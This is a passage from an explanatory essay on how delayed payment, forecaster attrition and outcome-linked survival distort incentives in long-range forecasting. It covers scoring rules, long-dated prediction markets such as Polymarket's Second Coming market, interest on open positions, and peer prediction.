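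An observer might learn something about a forecaster's beliefs from her actions, if she could reduce the risk. But if she gives $1,000 to help prevent human extinction, the gift reflects how likely she thinks extinction is, how much she thinks the money will help and how much she values humanity's survival. Someone who sees a small risk and a good way to reduce it may give as much as someone who sees a large risk but no good way to reduce it.

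The organiser could also look for a prize that the forecaster would value even if nobody were left. Suppose she wants an automated archive of human art and science to keep running for as long as possible. A machine could detect extinction, score her forecast and set how many years of power the archive gets. Her payment weight would then be above zero, but the organiser would have to know its value to infer her belief from her report.

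## What decades of delay do to effort and to the pool of forecasters

A forecaster with no stake in the outcome still has to wait for her reward. If the wait is equally long whatever the outcome, she discounts both possible payments by the same factor (the value to her today of a dollar paid when the question resolves). She still does best by reporting what she believes, but discounting shrinks what she gains by improving that belief, so she may have too little reason to do any research.

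Suppose a forecaster is paid by a Brier score scaled to a maximum of $1,000, and she thinks an event has a 50% chance. Some reading would move her estimate to 30% or 70%, with equal chances. She expects $750 without the reading and $790 with it, so the reading is worth $40 if she is paid at once. The table shows what it is worth if payment is delayed and she discounts at 5% a year, and repeats the calculation for a rare event.

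| What the reading would do | Payment at once | Payment in 50 years | Payment in 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move her from 50% to 30% or 70% | $40 | $3.49 | $1.03 |
| Move her from 1% to 0.5% or 1.5% | 2.5 cents | 0.2 cents | 0.06 cents |

Under the Brier payment, research is worth the average squared change it produces in the forecaster's belief. Learning that a 1% risk is actually 1.5% matters a great deal to someone planning for it, but that half-point change earns 1/1,600 as much as a change of 20 percentage points. The logarithmic score narrows this gap to a factor of about 62. It doesn't offset the delay, which divides all of these payments by the same amount.

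If the reading takes an afternoon that she values at $100, a 50-year delay raises the payment the organiser must offer from $2,500 to about $28,700 for the 50% event, and from $4 million to about $46 million for the 1% event.

The organiser can make these sums easier to fund by investing the money while everyone waits. If his fund earns 5% a year, $2,500 set aside today grows to $28,700 in 50 years, and the delay costs him nothing. Delay adds to his cost only if the forecaster discounts future payments at a higher rate than the fund earns. If the fund earns 2% and she discounts at 5%, he must set aside 4.3 times as much as for an immediate payment. Investing does not solve the problem of the $4 million for the rare event.

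### When a "yes" pays sooner than a "no"

Many long-range questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. The organiser can resolve such a question as "yes" on the day the event happens, but as "no" only at the deadline. If the organiser pays as soon as the answer is known, forecasters will discount the payment for a "no" outcome more heavily because it comes later.

Suppose the event in a 50-year question, if it happens, is equally likely to come at any time in the period. At a 5% discount rate, a dollar paid on the day of the event is worth about 37 cents today on average, and a dollar paid at the end of the period is worth about 9 cents. The payment weight a, the ratio of these two values, is therefore about 4.3, and a forecaster who believes the event has a 10% chance does best by reporting 32%.

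The organiser can prevent this by announcing the answer early and holding the money until the closing date. Points and reputation are harder to hold back, since a forecaster's standing may rise as soon as people hear the answer.

### Scoring rules that have to pay for research

A forecaster earns most of her Brier payment just by taking part. In the first example, she gets $750 on average for saying 50% without reading anything, and reading adds only $40. Economists have asked whether a different rule could make more of the payment depend on research.

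*Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989) models a planner who hires a forecaster of unknown skill. The forecaster can buy precision (one divided by the variance of her estimate) at a constant price per unit, but the planner can't verify the price or the precision. If the planner penalizes her squared error, the precision she buys under these assumptions rises with the square root of the stakes. If she discounts the penalty at 5% a year, a 50-year delay therefore cuts that precision by about 70%.

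Clemen (2002), in *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules*, treated scoring rules as contracts and relied on the fact that strictly proper ones reward greater expertise as well as honesty. In Clemen's model, the expert decides how many samples to collect before seeing any of them. A coin illustrates what delay does to that decision. Suppose every possible bias of the coin is equally likely, the forecaster must state the chance that one later toss will land heads, and she can buy practice tosses for $1 each. Under the $1,000 Brier payment, she does best by buying:

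- 11 tosses if the payment comes at once
- 2 tosses if it comes in 50 years
- none if it comes in 75 years, because even the first toss is then worth only 72 cents

Neyman uses a similar coin in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) to compare proper scoring rules by how precise the resulting forecasts are. All of these rules reward an honest final report, but the number of times a forecaster tosses the coin depends on the rule. Neyman and two co-authors worked out the best rules for the case where a toss costs almost nothing compared with the reward. Long delays push forecasters towards the opposite case, where even the first toss may not be worth its cost.

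In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) prove that when every payment must stay between zero and a fixed maximum, the rule that makes a single piece of research worth the most depends only on the forecaster's starting probability. The rule amounts to offering her a bet on either side of that probability. If the starting probability is 50% and the maximum is $1,000, she says which outcome is more likely and gets $1,000 if she is right. The reading raises her expected payment from $500 to $700, so it is worth $200, five times as much as under the Brier payment.

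For the 1% event, the organiser would let her choose between two promises:

- $1,000 if the event happens
- $10.10 if it doesn't

At a belief of 1%, each promise is worth $10. If the reading raises her belief to 1.5%, she takes the first promise, which is now worth $15. If it lowers her belief to 0.5%, she takes the second, which is worth $10.05. Her expected payment rises from $10 to about $12.53, so the reading is worth $2.53 to her, about a hundred times as much as under the Brier payment. The rule is also far cheaper for the organiser, who would expect to pay out about $990 under the Brier payment. But $2.53 is too little to pay for an afternoon's work, and after 50 years of discounting it is worth only 22 cents.

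Li and his co-authors call this rule "V-shaped" because her expected payment, graphed against her belief, is lowest at the starting probability and rises in a straight line on either side. All beliefs above 1% lead to the same choice, so the organiser learns only whether her belief is above or below 1%. He can learn more by mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule.

He also has to know what probability she starts with. Suppose he sets the terms for someone who starts at 1%, but she starts at 5% and the reading would move her to 4% or 6%. She would take the first promise whatever she read, so the reading would earn her nothing. Under the Brier payment, it would earn her 10 cents. Forecasters' estimates of the risk of human extinction differ by large factors, so a single set of terms would leave many of them with no reason to do research.

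The quadratic rule does much better when the organiser doesn't know the starting point. Li and colleagues prove that no rule chosen without that knowledge can beat it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Chen and Yu similarly show in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) that the quadratic and logarithmic rules are each the best for some kinds of ignorance about what the forecaster could find out.

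Long-range questions are also harder because a forecaster can keep learning about them for years, and her belief changes in the meantime even if she finds nothing. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) covers this kind of ongoing research. A V-shaped rule still induces the most effort in one of its settings, but the best rule generally differs from the best rule for a single piece of research.

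The organiser can't get more research by giving up on honesty, as Liu and Saona (2026) explain in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*. If the forecaster has a best report for each belief under some rule, the organiser can replace that rule with one that asks for her belief and pays her what her best report would have earned. Honesty is then optimal, and her reward for research hasn't changed.

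### Many questions and one budget

Li and his co-authors show that paying people by scoring each question separately and adding up the scores can waste most of the incentive. They had peer grading in mind, where students mark each other's work on several criteria, but the argument also applies to a forecasting tournament with many questions and a limited prize fund.

Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions, all starting at 50%, and a month of research has an independent 10% chance of settling each one. The forecaster expects to settle one question, which raises her expected payment by $50 if the organiser puts $100 on each. If he instead lets her pick one question after the research and puts the whole $1,000 on it, she has a 65% chance of having settled at least one, and the month raises her expected payment by about $326. With a 50-year delay, these gains fall to about $4 and $28.

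But she now has little reason to report carefully on the other nine questions. An organiser who wants a forecast on each of them has to spread the money more thinly.

### Points for quick guesses

Forecasting platforms mostly award points, and forecasters have complained that the points reward speed over care. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that in 2021 the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo criticised the scoring rule that Metaculus then used. They agreed that the rule was proper, but objected that on many questions forecasters gained points even if they were as wrong as possible, so someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would beat someone who spent an hour on one.

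Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, replied that the site becomes more useful as people make more predictions, and that a careful forecaster still earns far more on a given question than a careless one. He added that a lazy forecaster does best by copying the crowd, which leaves the crowd's forecast unchanged. Astral Codex Ten found this only partly reassuring, because copying makes the crowd look more confident than it is and discourages people who hope to show their skill.

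*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) includes an expert guess that a new Metaculus user could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community median without thinking. The guess came from one of the two, who was in the top 50. They also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters had done worse per question than the community prediction.

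Scoring forecasters against each other doesn't necessarily help. Some platforms compare a forecaster's Brier penalty with the average penalty of the others, and Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the average forecast can never lose under this scheme. Suppose three others say 10%, 20% and 60%, and a copier says 30%, their average. If the event happens, the copier's penalty is 0.49 and the others average 0.537. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.137. Either way the copier is ahead by 0.047, which on the $1,000 scale is a guaranteed $47, more than the $40 that the reading was worth. An organiser can remove this advantage by comparing each forecaster with the crowd's combined forecast, so that copying it earns exactly zero.

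Long delays make quick guesses more attractive than research. Under the $1,000 Brier payment, a forecast of 50% made in a few seconds is worth about $65 today, even if the money comes in 50 years. The afternoon of reading adds $3.49 to that value, so a forecaster with a free afternoon earns more by guessing on more questions.

If a platform ranks people by their average score, they are tempted to do the opposite and answer very few questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier penalty of 0.09 protects that average by skipping every question where the chance lies between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that chance exactly. She would answer only the nearly certain questions and leave others to forecast the uncertain ones, where her help is most needed.

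### Death and departure

The calculations so far assume that the forecaster will live to collect the payout. As Astral Codex Ten puts it, someone who wins a bet in 100 years may be "too dead to enjoy the money". A company might last that long, but its managers and shareholders want returns during their own lifetimes.

If her chance s of collecting doesn't depend on the outcome, it multiplies both payments and so acts as further discounting. The risk of death is concentrated late in life, so the effect depends on her age when the question resolves. A forecaster who is 30 in 2026 will be 54 in 2050, 79 in 2075 and 104 in 2100. Mortality barely affects her incentives for 2050 but nearly eliminates them for 2100. If she gives herself a 1% chance of collecting in 2100, the $40 worth of reading is worth about one cent to her today, as if she discounted at 11.7% a year instead of 5%.

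Forecasters can also fail to collect their reward because they lose interest or the organiser closes down. This has the same effect as death, as long as it is equally likely whichever answer turns out to be correct.

A forecaster's best report changes if her chance of collecting payment depends on the outcome. Suppose she thinks a major war has a 2% chance, and that she is half as likely to be alive to collect after a war as without one. By the payment-weight formula, her odds of 1 to 49 become 1 to 98, so she reports about 1%.

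The same bias can arise without anyone dying if the outcome affects whether the organiser can pay. Suppose a forecaster gives a severe economic depression a 20% chance, and thinks the organiser would be only a third as likely to stay solvent if one came. Her best report is about 8%. The bias can also push reports upwards. If the question is whether a drug that slows ageing will be on sale by 2060, and the organiser pays in 2100, a "yes" makes her more likely to be alive on payment day. If it doubles her chance of being alive then, and she thinks a "yes" is 10% likely, her best report is about 18%.

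Outcome-linked attrition can also defeat a rule that the organiser has tuned to reward research. In the earlier choice between $1,000 if the rare event happens and $10.10 if it doesn't, suppose the event is a war that would halve the forecaster's chance of collecting. If the reading raises her estimate to 1.5%, the first promise is worth $7.50 to her and the second is worth $9.95. She picks the second whatever she reads, so the reading is worthless. Under the plain Brier payment, the reading's value falls from 2.5 cents to about 0.6 cents. The organiser could repair the tuned rule by cutting the second promise to $5.05, but only if he knew how much the war would reduce her chance of collecting.

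### Who is left after some years

Even if each forecaster reports honestly, the crowd's forecast depends on who is still taking part. If 10% of the remaining forecasters leave each year, a pool of 1,000 shrinks to about 350 after ten years and about five after fifty.

Participation is low even in short contests. A blogger at Entropic Thoughts finished in the top 50 of a Metaculus cup with over 800 participants, but explained that almost all of them left most questions unanswered, so anyone who tried could beat more than 700 people "just by showing up". Serious effort was also hard to sustain in the XPT, which lasted only months. One participant recalled that it had faded by the time the experts and skilled generalists came to exchange views.

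When forecasters stop participating, their old forecasts usually remain. Suppose 100 people put an event at 10%, and then news arrives that should raise the figure to 40%. If only ten of them are still paying attention, the average rises to 13% and the median stays at 10%. Sempere and Lawsen describe crowd forecasts as "sticky" for this reason. They note that people who copy the average onto many questions also seldom return to update. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which helps as long as someone is still making them. On a question about 2100, if the organiser never deletes old forecasts, the average will eventually be made up largely of forecasts from people who have died.

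The incentive to update is weaker than the incentive to do the initial research. Suppose the organiser averages a forecaster's score over the 50 years a question is open, and some reading would let her adopt a better forecast one year sooner. She gains a fiftieth of the $40, or 80 cents. Near the start of the period, discounting cuts that to about seven cents. Some projects don't ask for updates at all. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, many of the XPT's questions ran for decades, but its forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, so the forecasts reflect their opinions as of that month.

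Attrition does more damage when the people who leave differ from those who stay. People whose time is most valuable gain the most by leaving, and they may also know the most. Beliefs can also affect who leaves. When only survivors are paid, an honest forecaster who gives extinction a 1% chance expects to receive $989.90 on the $1,000 scale, while one who gives it a 50% chance expects $375. Discounted at 5% a year over 50 years, those sums are worth $86 and $33 today. If taking part costs each of them $60 in time, the optimist stays and the pessimist leaves. In a pool with equal numbers of both, the average forecast then drops from 25.5% to 1%, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

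Sempere and Lawsen argue that competition for rank should also, over time, favour forecasters who share less of what they know, because sharing helps rivals overtake them. Of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus in 2021, one commented on 60% of the questions they answered, but seven commented on 15% or fewer. A top-ten forecaster said they had commented less as they realised that sharing didn't benefit them. A newcomer to a 50-year question would then find old forecasts with few explanations.

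A small pool also makes it harder for the organiser to use competition between forecasters. Osband compared two ways of dealing with forecasters of unknown skill: letting them reveal their skill through their choice of contract, or making them compete. Competition was usually much more valuable.

### Learning without results

People who forecast short-term events can find out where they went wrong. The Good Judgment Project, the research group that identified the first "superforecasters", ranked participants after seasons of about nine months with over 100 questions each. A 30-year-old who answers 100 questions with a 50-year horizon gets her first results at 80.

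Karger and colleagues call rapid accuracy feedback a prerequisite for learning. Without it, a forecaster can repeat the same mistake for her whole career, and organisers can't tell which forecasters to keep. Learning is even slower when the events are rare. Suppose she gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance. If the true chance is 3%, there is still about a 5% probability that none of them happens, which would make her forecasts look too high. If 1% is correct, there is a 63% probability that at least one happens, so she can learn almost nothing from a single surprise.

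*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a plan to compare XPT forecasters' accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050, to measure how well short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy. A forecaster who was 45 during the tournament will be 73 when the last of these questions resolve. By then, people will have had to make decades of decisions without knowing whether the best short-term forecasters were also the best long-term ones.

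### Forecasters who don't need the reward

Some forecasters care about their heirs, so the risk of dying before a payment arrives reduces its value to them less. Suppose a forecaster has a 1% chance of living until 2100 and values a dollar paid to her heirs half as much as a dollar paid to her. If her heirs will certainly be there to collect, a payment in 2100 is worth 50.5% of what it would be worth if she were sure to survive, compared with 1% if she cared only about money she received herself. She still discounts the payment for the wait.

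Heirs can also reduce the bias that arises when the outcome affects the forecaster's chance of survival. Suppose she has an 80% chance of living to collect her payment in peace and a 40% chance in war, and that her heirs survive in both cases. If she values money paid to them half as much as money paid to her, the payment is worth 90% of its full amount to her in peace and 70% in war. If she believes the chance of war is 2%, she will then report about 1.6%, compared with 1% if she cared only about herself. Heirs reduce the bias less if the war may kill them too, and not at all if the question is about extinction.

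Other forecasters do the work because they find it interesting or important, and delay doesn't weaken that motive. A person who would gladly spend the afternoon reading about pandemics doesn't care that it adds only $3.49 to her expected payment. Astral Codex Ten suggests using short-term questions to find out who forecasts well, then asking those people for long-term forecasts for free or for a flat fee. An organiser can pay a flat fee of $100 now for an afternoon's work, whereas under the Brier rule he would have to promise up to $2,500 at today's value to make the same afternoon worthwhile. But the fee is the same for careful and careless forecasts, so he has to rely on the forecaster's conscience or check her work, for instance by asking for written reasons.

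Karger and his co-authors put a lot of weight on motives of this kind. Their ideal participant has an intense desire to preserve sentient life and a "monastic commitment" to matching her judgments to reality. They concede that few people fit this description, and propose testing different mixtures of money and recognition, such as titles for people who write the best questions or the most persuasive explanations. Some psychologists think that adding rewards might backfire, because people who get paid for something they enjoy start to see it as work. Karger and his co-authors side with those who think that rewards strengthen people's own interest when people see the rewards as honouring an achievement.

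People who strongly want to prevent a disaster may work hard on their forecasts but report them dishonestly. Karger and his co-authors predict that people who think a catastrophe is imminent will be the most willing to overstate the risk, and to insist that they believe the inflated figure, because they think the stakes justify the deception. An exaggerated forecast soon lowers the forecaster's score if the question resolves next year, but someone who exaggerates a risk for 2100 to get policymakers' attention gets that attention now and will probably never see the score.

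## Why prices in long-dated prediction markets are not probabilities

A forecaster who is paid late under a scoring rule still does best by reporting what she believes. But traders in a prediction market pay now and collect later, so the price of a bet on a distant event can stay far from the probability they assign to the event, even when they all agree on that probability.

A typical market on a yes-or-no question offers a "yes" contract that pays $1 if the event happens and a "no" contract that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one will pay, so the exchange takes $1 for the pair and holds it until the question resolves. If "yes" costs 30 cents, "no" costs 70. People usually read the 30-cent price as a 30% probability, because a trader who believes the chance is higher expects to profit from buying "yes", and one who believes it is lower expects to profit from buying "no".

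Reading a price as a probability ignores how long traders must wait to be paid. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a trader who can buy "yes" for 50 cents and believes the event has a 60% chance. She expects to gain 10 cents per contract whether the market resolves tomorrow or in five years. Over five years that is a 20% return, while a bond that yields 4% a year would earn her 22% with much less risk.

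### The range of prices at which nobody trades

Let p be the probability a trader believes, T the number of years until the market resolves, and i the yearly return she could earn elsewhere. Assume that she cares only about expected profit and that the exchange pays no interest. A "yes" contract is then worth p(1 + i)^−T to her today, and she buys it only if it costs less. A "no" contract is worth (1 − p)(1 + i)^−T. Since it costs $1 minus the price of "yes", she buys it only if "yes" costs more than 1 − (1 − p)(1 + i)^−T. She therefore stays out of the market if the price of "yes" is between

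p(1 + i)^−T and 1 − (1 − p)(1 + i)^−T.

Suppose every trader believes that an event has a 5% chance of happening within ten years, and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in ten years is worth 67.6 cents today, so "yes" is worth 3.4 cents and "no" is worth 64.2 cents. If "yes" trades at 30 cents and "no" at 70, nobody gains by buying either, so the price can stay at 30 cents even though everyone believes the probability is 5%.

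| Years until the market resolves | No-trade range if everyone believes 5% | No-trade range if everyone believes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 to 8.7 cents | 48.1 to 51.9 cents |
| 10 | 3.4 to 35.8 cents | 33.8 to 66.2 cents |
| 50 | 0.7 to 86.6 cents | 7.0 to 93.0 cents |

The width of the range doesn't depend on what the traders believe. In the ten-year market it is 32.4 cents, because traders pay $1 for a pair of contracts worth 67.6 cents today.

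A trader pays her stake today, so a delay reduces the present value of her payout but not of her stake. A forecaster paid by a scoring rule avoids this problem because she puts up no money.

### How waiting pushes prices towards 50 cents

Traders usually disagree, and a long wait drives some of them out of the market. Suppose 100 traders have $100 each. Twenty believe an event has a 60% chance, and the other 80 believe it has a 5% chance. The exchange must sell equal numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts, so if everyone bets all their money, the price of "yes" equals the share of the money bet on it. In a market that resolves tomorrow, the price is 20 cents.

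If the market resolves in ten years, the 80 sceptics won't pay 80 cents for a "no" contract that is worth 64 cents to them today. The other 20 traders value "yes" at 40.5 cents today, so they keep bidding. The price of "yes" rises from 20 cents to 35.8 cents, even though no one has changed their mind about the outcome. At that price, the sceptics are indifferent to buying "no", and enough of them can take the other side.

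For events that most traders think likely, the price falls towards 50 cents instead. In both cases, the side that expects to win has to lock up more money for each cent of profit. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) proves that a little discounting has this effect for a wide range of distributions of belief. Limited budgets can pull prices towards 50 cents even without a delay. In the example, the average belief is 16%, but the price was 20 cents even when the market resolved the next day.

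Page and Clemen tested their model on data from 1,787 markets that opened on the exchange Intrade between 2002 and 2007. The data covered 512,612 transactions on sports, politics and other events. To stop the busiest markets from dominating the results, Page and Clemen drew ten transactions from each group of linked markets, such as those on the same election. They then compared the prices with how often the events happened.

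| Price of "yes" | How often the event happened, all markets | How often it happened, political markets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained, as the model predicts. But traders also know less about distant events, which could bias prices if they start from 50% and adjust too little. Knowing less doesn't have to bias prices, since someone who knows only that it rains on 30% of days can say 30% every day and be right on average. Page and Clemen show that discounting is enough to explain the pattern, but they don't rule out other causes.

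Their model also fails near 0 and 100 cents. If savings earn 5%, nobody who wants a profit should pay more than about 95 cents for a contract with a year to run. Some Intrade traders did, and the most extreme prices were close to accurate. Among other explanations, they suggest that some traders enjoy gambling and some want to influence the price.

Traders could have tried to profit from the bias by buying "yes" above 50 cents and selling it below 50 cents. In the later half of the markets, this strategy earned an average of 9.55%, but a trader who discounted the future at 25% a year would have gained nothing. That rate is high, but perhaps not for a gambler who wants to bet the same money again next week. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) similarly treats prices as discounted probabilities and attributes a substantial share of the apparent error in long-horizon markets to delayed payment.

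### Betting on the return of Jesus Christ

When almost no trader expects an event, it is easier to see what affects its price besides its probability. In March 2025, Polymarket, an exchange where people bet with cryptocurrency, opened a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. The price of "Yes" reached 5 cents within three days and then settled at about 3 cents.

Eric Neyman (2025) explains why nobody pushed the price lower in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*. To bet the price down to 1 cent, traders would have had to lock up more than $1 million until the end of the year to win about $13,000. The no-trade formula gives almost the same price as the market did. With about nine months left, a trader who is certain that Christ won't return and can earn 4% a year elsewhere buys "no" only if "yes" costs more than 3 cents.

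This doesn't explain why anyone bought "yes". Neyman doubts that the buyers were sincere believers, that they were joking, or that they expected Polymarket to resolve the question wrongly. He prefers a theory from a friend who trades there that the buyers were betting on other traders' future need for cash. Suppose someone buys "no" for 97 cents in March. In November she sees a much better bet on the New York mayoral election, but her money is tied up. She sells her "no" contract for 95 cents, which lifts "yes" to 5 cents, and a person who bought "yes" at 3 cents can sell at a profit.

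In late October, before the 2024 US presidential election, contracts on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky, a safe Republican state, cost about 0.3 cents. On election day they rose to about 1.5 cents because people who had bet against her wanted cash for other bets. Anyone who had bought in October could then sell for about five times what they had paid, even though Neyman put her real chance of winning the state at about 0.1%.

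Other explanations may also be partly right. According to one commenter on the post, a prominent trader who said he knew the largest "yes" holders thought the need for cash was part of the explanation, along with Polymarket's rewards for traders who post offers to buy and sell. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* says that traders who post offers on both sides earn more, so someone may bid for "yes" just to earn the reward. IBTimes UK's *Jesus Christ's Second Coming* (2026) reports that John Holden, a professor of business law, compared the buyers to people who buy lottery tickets. Some commenters thought Neyman had dismissed jokers and believers too quickly.

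Polymarket opened a second market on whether "yes" in the 2026 version of its Second Coming market would trade above 5 cents on 17 February. Gizmodo's *Checking In on Polymarket* cites the lawyer Ted Frank's explanation that people who had bet that it would were buying "yes" in the main market to push its price up. InGame reports that the price rose from about 2.5 cents to 4.7 cents. If the price were a probability, that rise would mean the Second Coming had become nearly twice as likely.

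Traders staked $3.3 million on the 2025 question, and "no" paid an annual return of 5.5% to those who bought around Easter, when "yes" was most expensive, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). That was better than US Treasury bills, but they also had to trust a cryptocurrency exchange with their money.

### Paying interest on open positions

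An exchange can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on traders' stakes. Intrade did this for balances above $20,000, but its long-term prices were still biased. Page and Clemen suspect that the threshold was too high, or that traders wanted more than a bank's interest rate.

The US exchange Kalshi began paying interest on both cash and open positions in October 2024, at 4.05% a year. In November 2026 it was paying 3.50% to eligible US users with an average monthly balance of at least $250. Polymarket followed in September 2025 and pays 4.00% a year, but only in markets that it selects. The most distant markets on its March 2026 list were about the 2028 US elections, and the list didn't include the market on Jesus Christ. Both exchanges can change their rates at any time, so a trader can't count on them for a contract that runs for decades.

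Suppose an exchange added 3.5% a year to the dollar it pays the winner of the ten-year contract. For traders who put the probability at 5% and could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the no-trade range would shrink from 3.4–35.8 cents to 4.8–9.5 cents. If they could earn 10% a year in the stock market, the range would still be 2.7–48.3 cents, though stocks carry risk. The real schemes pay slightly less to a trader whose contracts lose value, because they pay interest on the current market price. If she buys $500 of contracts and the price halves, she earns interest on $250.

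Maresca tested interest payments in 400 simulated markets. In each market, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 played ten traders. Each trader had $10,000 and some evidence about an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%.

| | Resolves in 4 days, no interest | Resolves in 2 years, no interest | Resolves in 2 years, 4% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
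| Share of wealth held in contracts | 75% | 17% | 62% |

Paying interest removed about 83% of the error that the longer wait had added. Without interest, that error was only 0.72 percentage points, compared with the roughly 6 that an economic model had predicted. If traders can earn a 4% return elsewhere, they have no financial reason to trade a two-year contract on a 5% event while its price is between 4.6 and 12.2 cents, so these traders came much closer to the truth than their financial incentives required.

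The simulation may understate the problem in real markets. Maresca left out cautious traders because they had rarely taken part in trial runs, and they are the traders a long wait is most likely to deter. Two years is also short for many questions about catastrophes. Maresca contrasts the simulation's small effect with a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 points in Intrade markets with more than 100 days left. But Page and Clemen found the 4.7-point gap across all their markets, regardless of the time left.

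### What interest can't repair

Interest can't make the price of a contract on human extinction reflect how likely traders think extinction is. Suppose a "yes" contract pays $1 if humanity is extinct in ten years, and a "no" contract pays $1 if humanity survives. If a trader has to hold "yes" until then, it is worth nothing to her, whatever she believes, because she won't be alive to spend the payout. "No" pays only if humanity survives, but her savings are also useful only in that case, so the chance of extinction doesn't affect her choice between them. If her savings would otherwise earn 4% a year, she buys "no" whenever "yes" costs more than 32.4 cents, whether she puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. Any price from zero to 32.4 cents is stable because traders like her have no reason to buy either contract.

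If the exchange now pays the full 4%, the no-trade range for each contract shrinks to a single price. For an ordinary contract, that price is the probability traders assign to the event. For the extinction contract, it is zero, because "no" earns more than savings whenever "yes" costs anything, and nobody wants to hold "yes" to the end.

A trader might still buy "yes" on extinction, hoping to resell it when other people become worried. Buyers of "yes" on Jesus Christ's return may have been in a similar position, since one commenter on Neyman's post pointed out that people would probably stop using money if it happened. But a price that depends on resale reflects what traders expect others to pay. Later buyers of an extinction contract can't use the final payment either. Pessimists who keep buying "yes" lose their stakes to optimists until extinction comes, whereas an advance-payment bet would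 give them money to spend at the start.

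## Peer prediction: paying forecasters by what other forecasters report

If a question will resolve too late or never, an organiser can put it to several forecasters now and pay each one according to how their report relates to someone else's. Because the organiser pays immediately, the money is worth as much to a forecaster who expects a catastrophe as to one who doesn't. The difficulty is rewarding forecasters for what they know, and not just for guessing what others will say.

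### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme pays two forecasters if they give the same answer, but this penalises anyone who learns something unusual. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes an alternative called "peer prediction", mainly for product reviews. It also suggests the method for outcomes too far in the future to motivate people now.

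In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pleases 85% of the people who try it, and a bad one pleases 45%. A customer who dislikes the product concludes it is probably bad, but still thinks the next customer has a 54% chance of liking it. If the organiser pays customers for agreeing with each other, she does best by saying she liked it. Similarly, a forecaster who finds alarming evidence about a rare disaster may expect most of her colleagues to have found nothing, in which case she would earn more by keeping quiet.

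### Turning a report into a prediction

Peer prediction pays a forecaster for predicting a colleague's report, but the organiser makes the prediction for her, based on her own report. For example, if the question is whether some risk is high or low, the organiser uses her answer to estimate how likely her colleague is to answer "high".

1. Everyone, including the organiser, starts from the same probabilities, called a "common prior". Here, high and low are equally likely.
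2. Each forecaster studies the question and receives a "signal", a private piece of information. It matches the truth with probability 70%, and everyone knows this figure.
3. She reports her signal. The organiser picks another forecaster, the "reference forecaster", and calculates how likely that person is to report "high", given what the first one reported.
4. He applies a proper scoring rule to this probability, using the reference forecaster's actual report in place of the missing outcome.

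A forecaster who sees "high" believes that the risk is high with probability 70%. The chance that her colleague also sees "high" is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. If she had seen "low", it would be 42%. Under the logarithmic score, she can expect

0.58 × ln 0.58 + 0.42 × ln 0.42 = −0.68 if she reports "high", and

0.58 × ln 0.42 + 0.42 × ln 0.58 = −0.73 if she lies and reports "low".

Honesty is her best choice as long as she expects her colleague to be honest. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing her behaviour alone. The disappointed customer has the same incentive, since she expects −0.69 if she admits she disliked the product and −0.75 if she says she liked it.

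Paying a forecaster by her colleague's report gives her less reason to do research than paying her by a known outcome would. The signal moves her belief about the risk by 20 percentage points, but her belief about her colleague's report by only 8. Under the $1,000 Brier payment, that signal was worth $40 when the outcome was known without delay. Here it is worth $6.40, provided the organiser lets people who did no research say so and scores them at 50%. That is still more than the $3.49 it was worth when she had to wait 50 years for her money.

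Larger payments can also outweigh a forecaster's wish to mislead. In the logarithmic example, lying lowers her score by about 0.052 points on average. If an exaggerated warning is worth $1,000 to her, the organiser must pay more than about $19,400 per point to make honesty more attractive.

If forecasters arrive one at a time over many years, the organiser can score each one against the next. The last forecaster then has nobody to be scored against and no reason to be honest. The one before her can't rely on her report, so he has no reason to be honest either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier forecaster. Miller and colleagues solve this by treating the last three as a group. The organiser keeps their reports secret until he has all three, then scores the first against the second, the second against the third and the third against the first.

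### What the organiser has to know

The organiser has to calculate the same probability that the forecaster would. Suppose his prior probability that the risk is high is 50%, but hers is 10%. After a "high" signal, she raises hers to 21% and gives her colleague a 38% chance of reporting "high". The organiser will score her as if she had put that chance at 58% if she says "high", or 42% if she says "low". The second figure is closer to her belief, so she says "low" and expects a score of −0.67 instead of −0.74. She would also say "low" after a "low" signal, so he learns nothing from her report.

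Miller and colleagues suggest also asking forecasters for their priors, preferably before they receive their signals. If the organiser uses her 10% prior in his calculation, honesty is again her best choice, but she now loses only 0.009 points by lying after a "high" signal. Like Hanson's insurance game, this method comes too late for experts who have already studied the question.

A forecaster may also know things about her colleagues that the organiser doesn't. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a panel reviewing research proposals, who can tell which ones the computer scientists will like. If the organiser asks only for her own opinion, she may shift her answer towards what she expects them to say. In a small field where people read each other's work, most forecasters have some knowledge of this kind.

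### When everyone says "low"

Now suppose all the forecasters expect each other to say "low" whatever they have seen. The organiser treats each report of "low" as a 58% prediction that the reference forecaster will also say "low", and she always does.
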